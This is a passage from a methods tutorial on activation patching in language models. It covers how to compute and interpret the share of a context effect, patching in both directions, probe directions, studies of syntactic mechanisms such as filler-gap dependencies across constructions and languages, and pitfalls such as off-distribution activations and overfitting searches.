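4. Repeat this for other layers and positions.

The two contexts need the same number of tokens, so that their positions correspond. Suppose the target's surprisal in the patched run is 19.6 bits. The share of the context effect that moved with the activation is

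[S(control) − S(patched)] / [S(control) − S(test)] = (20.5 − 19.6) / (20.5 − 19.3) = 0.9 / 1.2 = 75%.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, uses a formula of the same form. When the model reaches *orchestra*, it has read in one run that Maria plays and in the other that Paul plays. In this example, the activation for that word alone produces most of the effect, even though the rest of the input still comes from the control.

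Two checks catch most programming errors. Copying a run's own activation back into it should change nothing. Copying one layer's activations at every position, including the target positions, from one run into the other should transfer 100% of the effect, because the later layers compute everything from those activations.

The share can be negative if the activation makes the target more surprising, and it can exceed 100%. It is also unstable for items with a small context effect. If the context effect is 0.1 bits and copying the activation lowers the target's surprisal by 0.3 bits, the share is 300%. It is therefore better to average both quantities over all items before dividing. The shares for different activations need not add up to 100%, since the same information can pass through several of them in turn. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points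 out that an activation copied from a late layer already includes what earlier layers computed. A large share therefore shows that the information passes through that activation, but the model may have computed it earlier.

Weaknesses in the contexts also affect patching. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds the activations that deal with the landmark, while patching between the first prompt and an Italian translation of it finds those that deal with the language. If only the test context contained the word *orchestra*, the copied activation might carry just that word's association with *violin*.

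### Copying in both directions

The researcher can also copy the activation the other way, from the control run into the test run. Copying from test to control asks whether the activation is sufficient to produce the effect, and copying from control to test asks whether it is necessary. The answers can differ. Suppose two components, A and B, carry the information about Maria:

| How the model combines A and B | Copy A from test to control | Copy A from control to test |
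|---|---|---|
| It needs both | No effect appears | The effect disappears |
| Either is enough | The full effect appears | The effect remains |

A researcher who used only one direction would miss the role of A in one of these cases.

Switching a component off is a cruder test because it removes everything the component contributes, not just what differs between the contexts. It can still help narrow down which components matter, as it did for the attention heads behind contextual entrainment. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) used it to study priming between languages. They trained small bilingual models, each on English and one of 15 other languages, and used translations of the English test sentences as primes. By switching off selected units, they found that attention in the last layers carries the prime's influence into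 the prediction, while the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, do not.

### Reading information and changing it

A probe might recover who plays in the orchestra from the activation for *orchestra*. To test whether the model uses this information, a researcher can change only the part of the activation that the probe reads. An activation is a long list of numbers, and a linear probe reads it along one direction, **a**. If **b** is the activation to be changed, **s** is the one from the other run and **a** has length 1, the new activation is

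**b** + (**s** · **a** − **b** · **a**) **a**.

If each activation has only two numbers, with **b** = (2, 5), **s** = (6, 1) and **a** = (1, 0), the result is (6, 5). The value along **a** comes from the other run, and the rest is unchanged.

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared methods for choosing the direction, using 29 grammatical tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject. The methods included training a probe and distributed alignment search, which adjusts the direction until copying along it makes the model predict the other run's next word. The table gives the average change in log odds for the largest model tested, Pythia 6.9B. The second column adjusts for how well each method could make the model produce arbitrary pairings of inputs and outputs. It uses a different scale, so values can only be compared within a column.

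| Source of the direction | Effect | Effect adjusted for arbitrary pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between the two classes' average activations | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The probe's direction had a clear effect, so in these tasks probes found information that the model can use. The search had by far the largest effect, but partly because it could force almost any output. After adjusting for this, the probe scored higher in every model with at least 160 million parameters.

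### Do questions and relative clauses share a mechanism?

In "I know what Ann bought yesterday", *what* is linked to the gap after *bought*. Linguists call this kind of link a filler-gap dependency. It also occurs in "I know who the man liked", in relative clauses, and in sentences such as "It was the boy that the man liked".

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) tested whether the 2023 Pythia models process seven filler-gap constructions in the same way. They used distributed alignment search to find one direction in the activations at a given layer and position. They then took a sentence with a filler, such as *who*, and copied its value along that direction into a matched sentence without one, such as "I know that the man liked", which still needs an object. If the model then predicted a full stop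 instead of *him*, the copy had transferred the dependency. They measured the effect as the change in log odds between the two continuations, in nats.

To test for sharing, Boguraev and colleagues learned the direction from all the constructions except one and applied it to the one left out. The published regression coefficients for the model with 1.4 billion parameters imply these average effects in sentences with one clause:

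| Sentences used for testing | Copied at the filler (*who*) | Copied at the verb (*liked*) |
|---|---|---|
| Construction used in the search, same animacy | 4.0 | 11.6 |
| Construction left out, same animacy | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Construction used in the search, different animacy | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| Construction left out, different animacy | 0.5 | 6.8 |

At the verb, almost the whole effect transferred to a construction not used in the search, compared with about half at the filler. Animacy, the difference between *who* and *what*, mattered more than the construction, although it doesn't change the sentence's structure.

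The verb is the last word before the prediction, so a direction found there might simply favor full stops. One control tests this by contrasting verbs that need an object with verbs like *ran* that don't. The expected continuations are again *him* and a full stop, but there is no filler. The other control uses subject-verb agreement. Transfer to both controls was significantly weaker at every position, so a general preference for full stops is an unlikely explanation.

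Transfer was also weaker across clauses. In "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", a direction learned from shorter sentences lost much of its effect at *said* and recovered towards *liked*. Directions learned from frequent constructions tended to work on others, and rare constructions tended to respond to directions learned elsewhere. However, directions learned from relative clauses, the most frequent construction, transferred little.

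Boguraev and colleagues leave open whether this uneven transfer means the models apply a rule imperfectly or that the categories are just as fuzzy in people. They also note that they tested only English and that sentences built from templates differ from natural ones.

Later work supports the shared mechanism but is more critical of the search. In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) studied a small model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child encounters by age 12. The effect was 10.6 within questions and 9.8 within sentences like "The author, the teacher liked". It was 6.2 from questions to those sentences and 7.8 in reverse. They conclude that the model's representation is shared but partly specific to each construction.

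Kumon and Yanaka (2026) used ordinary patching in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*. This method involves no training, so it cannot be fitted to particular sentences. In Pythia 1B, the same few attention heads contributed to all seven constructions. When the test sentences had new words and templates, patching gave nearly the same results, but the directions from distributed alignment search largely stopped working. Strengthening three of the heads improved or maintained the model's accuracy on an existing set of filler-gap tests. It also helped with some other long-distance relations, so the heads may have a more general function. The study found no such common mechanism for words like *any* and *ever*, which usually need a negative context or a question.

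### From one language to another

In August 2026, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues extended the same approach to 15 languages and four multilingual models in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. They studied number agreement ("the man is", "the men are"), gender agreement between a name and a pronoun, and filler-gap dependencies.

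They first checked the models' surprisals with a crossed design. An item counted as correct only if each continuation was less surprising after its own context than after the other context. Accuracy was at least 90% in 115 of the 128 combinations of model, language and construction. It was sensible to check this first, because looking for the source of an effect is of little use if the effect doesn't appear in the output.

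Next, they learned a direction in one language and applied it in the others. As a control, they kept the contexts but replaced the continuations with unrelated words, so that "The man" and "The men" were paired with *dog* and *give* instead of *is* and *are*. A direction that encodes number should have little influence on the choice between *dog* and *give*. Transfer to other languages was significantly stronger than the effect on these unrelated words, and stronger than transfer to a different construction. It also increased with the grammatical similarity of the two languages.

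Another control used new but grammatical continuations, such as *has* and *have*. For number agreement, transfer to these was again clearly stronger than the effect on random labels. For filler-gap dependencies, the difference was in the expected direction but was not significant at most positions. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues attribute this partly to the smaller sample of seven languages.

Their random labels test a direction after the search has found it, so they don't show whether the search could have found an equally effective direction for *dog* and *give* if it had trained on those words. The adjustment by Arora and colleagues addresses that question, and a careful study would include both controls. Even then, the method shows only that a feature such as number affects the output, and Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues acknowledge that it does not reveal the complete mechanism.

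### Predicting behavior on new inputs

If a model uses a feature, that feature should still help predict the model's behavior when irrelevant details of the input change. Huang, Tao and colleagues tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), using Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. They tried to predict whether the model's answers would be correct, first on familiar inputs and then on altered ones.

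Their most successful method is a form of patching. It takes the part of the new input's activation that carries the key information and copies it into several inputs the model has answered correctly. If the answers change as they should, the method predicts that the model will get the new input right. The table gives the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5. For patching and the model's confidence, it shows the better of the versions tested.

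| Task and alteration | Model's confidence | Probe of features without a causal role | Probe of causal features | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out which person receives something; names in another language | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Decide whether a price is within a range; different currency | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Recall a fact; different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
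| Follow an instruction; greater length | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Patching gave the best predictions for eight of the ten alterations. Success on familiar inputs can be misleading. In the price task, for example, a probe of the last token in the prompt scored 0.96 on such inputs, better than patching at 0.91. With a different currency, the probe's score fell to 0.63, while patching's fell only to 0.86.

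The advantage was smaller where researchers knew less about the mechanism. On familiar multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the model's confidence did slightly better than patching. Huang and colleagues predicted whether answers were correct, not context effects, so their results support patching only indirectly here. The results suggest that an activation with a causal role in one set of sentences is a better guide to other sentences than one that a probe can merely read.

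### How patching can mislead

**A patched activation may be unlike any the model normally produces.** Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations that normally lie within a circle. If the radius is 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are normal. Combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other can give (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center, outside the circle. They found that three common intervention methods produce such abnormal activations. These are harmless if they don't change what later layers compute, but they can also activate pathways that the model never uses on real text, and the researcher may still see the expected result.

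Copying a whole activation avoids mixing parts of two activations, though its combination with the rest of the run may still be unusual. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags patched activations that lie more than 2 units from the average, with distance scaled by the activations' usual spread. That threshold is too strict for activations with many dimensions, because a typical activation with 100 independent, normally distributed dimensions is about 10 units away. A better check compares the patched activation's distance with the distances of activations from unmodified runs.

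When researchers disable an attention head, others sometimes take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the other heads made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, a head that normally contributes 1 bit would appear to contribute only 0.3 bits. A small loss is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Copying the component's activation into the control run, or disabling it together with its likely backups, can reveal its role.

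**A flexible enough search can find structure that isn't there.** In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a search without limits on its complexity can match any neural network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they perfectly matched an algorithm to language models that had random weights and could not do the task. The proof does not apply to searches restricted to linear directions, but Kumon and Yanaka found that these can overfit too. Researchers can guard against this by keeping the search simple, running it on a model with random weights and on random labels, and testing the result on new words and sentence types.

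Ordinary patching has a milder version of this problem. A model with 24 layers and a context of 12 tokens has 288 places to copy from, and the largest measured effect will partly reflect chance. Using half of the items to choose the place and the other half to measure its effect removes this bias.

### When to look inside the model

Patching is worthwhile when the claim is about a representation or mechanism, or when two explanations predict the same surprisals but different activations. It also helps in judging whether an effect is likely to extend to new kinds of text. It adds little if the question is only whether the output depends on the context, and it should be done only after the context effect has proved clearly larger than chance and has held up under the controls.

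The amount of computation needed varies widely. Ordinary patching needs only one extra run for each item and place, whereas Boguraev and colleagues used two graphics processors for about 12 hours of training and 250 hours of evaluation per model size. Researchers can avoid much of this computation by testing whole layers first, then individual heads only where there is an effect.

Patching is impossible if a company provides only output probabilities. The researcher can then write new items on which the remaining explanations predict different surprisals, as with the piano in front of Ali and behind Ali, and record the predictions before testing the model. Results that match one explanation's predictions support a claim about what the output depends on, but not one about internal states. Repeating the test on an open model and patching that model can show that a proposed mechanism is possible,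 but not that the closed model uses it, since models with very similar outputs can differ inside.
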